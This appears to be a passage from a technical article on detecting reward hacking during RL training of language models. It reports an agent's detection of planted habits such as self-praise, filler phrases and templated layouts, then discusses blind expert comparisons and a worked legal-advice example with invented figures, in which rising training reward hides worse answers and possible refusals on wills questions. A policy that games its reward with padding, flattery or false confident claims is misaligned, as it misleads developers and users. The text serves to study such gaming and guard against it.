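| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478–492 | 482 | Comments about the answer itself |
| Particular words, VerInstruct | 115–161 | 132 | Wordiness and overuse of "empower" |
| Particular words, HealthBench | 91–95 | 86 | Growing length, with "feel free" as evidence |
| Warm tone, HealthBench | 68–79 | 75 | Padding with comments about the answer |
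| Fixed layout, VerInstruct | 301–443 | 383 | A formatting template |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460–466 | 454 | Self-praise |

The agent found hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when the hacking started differed from the researchers' preferred dates by 120 steps in total, 82 of them from the fixed layout, which spread gradually and had no clear starting point. Only two estimates fell outside the reference ranges, by 11 steps in total. The agent's descriptions of the hacking were less reliable than its dates. For example, a developer who read "growing length" might add a length penalty and leave the bonus for "feel free" in place.

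General-purpose coding agents also detected hacking in every run, though their total errors were larger, at 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor that read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps missed three of the six runs, and giving it the scores didn't help. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal, and the habit becomes obvious only when you compare outputs over time.

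Wang and colleagues didn't test the agent on any run without hacking, so these results don't include a false-alarm rate. A detector that always raised an alarm would also have detected hacking in all six runs, though it couldn't have shown when it began. The agent could raise false alarms on runs without hacking, because real improvements also spread through high-scoring outputs. For example, if a policy learns to state the recommended dose, the log will show a once-rare feature becoming common and earning higher scores.

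The agent also searched completed logs, so it could start from late outputs, where the habit was already obvious. Monitoring a run in progress would be harder. The planted habits could all be seen by reading the outputs, but a log of prompts and outputs can't show that a confident claim is false.

### Comparisons by people

Human raters can judge the answers instead, but they need enough expertise, time and access to sources to check what an answer claims. Wen and colleagues found that a persuasive policy can mislead rushed readers. Gehrmann notes that metrics and reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, so a non-expert panel may be less reliable than the evaluator it is supposed to check.

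The raters also shouldn't know which policy wrote an answer. Wang and colleagues followed this principle in a small audit of CHERRL. Five of them independently marked the planted habit as absent, weak or dominant in 120 outputs from before, around and after the start of hacking. They saw the outputs in random order, without training steps or scores, after practising on separate examples. Pairs of raters agreed on 85% of the outputs on average, and all five agreed on 71%. But they were looking for a known habit, which is easier than judging quality.

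Raters can compare the quality of two answers to the same prompt, one from the starting policy and one from the trained policy, shown in random order without saying which is which. If the trained policy ends every answer with the same friendly line, raters will soon recognise it, which weakens the blinding. Removing the line before the comparison would prevent this.

Length needs similar care, because a trained policy often writes much longer answers. One option is to compare only pairs of similar length, but if nearly all of the trained policy's answers are much longer than the originals, few pairs will match and those few will be unusual. Giving both policies the same word limit avoids this problem but tests them under a condition that users may never impose, so the comparison is worth running both with and without the limit. If the trained policy wins only without the limit, its advantage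 depends on the extra text, and raters can check whether that text is useful and true.

Evaluators should also break down the results by kind of question, because Yue and Vance found that an acceptable average can hide the loss of a whole category. This takes many comparisons. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a result of 55% could easily be chance. With 50 comparisons in one category, the standard error is about 7 points. A fall from 50% to 30% would stand out, but a fall to 40% might not. With a limited budget, it makes sense to concentrate on categories where the training judge often rejects right answers.

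### Reading a run when the measurements disagree

Suppose a developer trains a policy to give legal advice, using one judge model to score its answers against a rubric. A panel of models from other families scores the same answers against the same rubric. At each checkpoint, lawyers with time to check the law blindly compare the policy's answers with those of the starting policy. They make 400 comparisons, 100 in each of four areas of law, and both policies have the same word limit. The figures in this example are invented.

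| Measurement | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Panel reward | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Lawyers preferring the trained policy | – | 58% | 51% | 44% |
| Rent and repairs | – | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Debt | – | 61% | 56% | 50% |
| Benefits | – | 60% | 52% | 42% |
| Wills | – | 45% | 32% | 24% |

The answers have probably improved by step 200. The panel confirms most of the rise in training reward, and the lawyers' overall preference is about three standard errors above 50%. The result for wills is only one standard error below 50%, so it could be due to chance.

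Between steps 200 and 400, the training reward rises by 0.11 and the panel reward by only 0.02. The judge is probably giving credit for criteria that the answers don't meet, and a stronger judge should reduce this. But undeserved credit doesn't explain why the lawyers like the answers less. According to the panel, the answers meet slightly more of the rubric than before, so they have probably become worse in a way the rubric doesn't cover, such as by including false statements.

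The panel can test this explanation by comparing the answers again without the rubric. If it now prefers the starting policy, the rubric is probably at fault. If it still prefers the trained policy, the lawyers may be noticing legal errors that all the models miss, and the developer should ask them to list the errors they found.

At step 400, the trained policy is clearly better on rent and clearly worse on wills, even though the overall preference of 51% suggests that training has made no difference. The policy may have started declining questions about wills, which the developer can check by counting refusals. If the training judge has been rejecting correct answers about wills, the developer needs to correct those verdicts, because stopping training earlier only limits the damage.

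The training reward is highest at step 600, but the lawyers prefer the starting policy to that checkpoint. Of these checkpoints, the developer should keep step 200 and test it on new prompts, including extra questions about wills.

Other combinations of results would call for different checks. If the panel reward had risen as fast as the training reward while the lawyers' preference fell, replacing the judge would probably not help, and the developer should look at the rubric first. If the lawyers' preference had risen while the panel reward stayed flat, the policy might have improved in ways the rubric doesn't measure, or it might have become more persuasive. Checking a sample of claims against the statutes would help distinguish these two possibilities. Even if every measurement had risen in every area, the answers could still contain mistakes that the lawyers and the models all miss. To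 find those, the developer would have to follow up with the people who acted on the advice, for instance by checking how many of the wills turned out valid.
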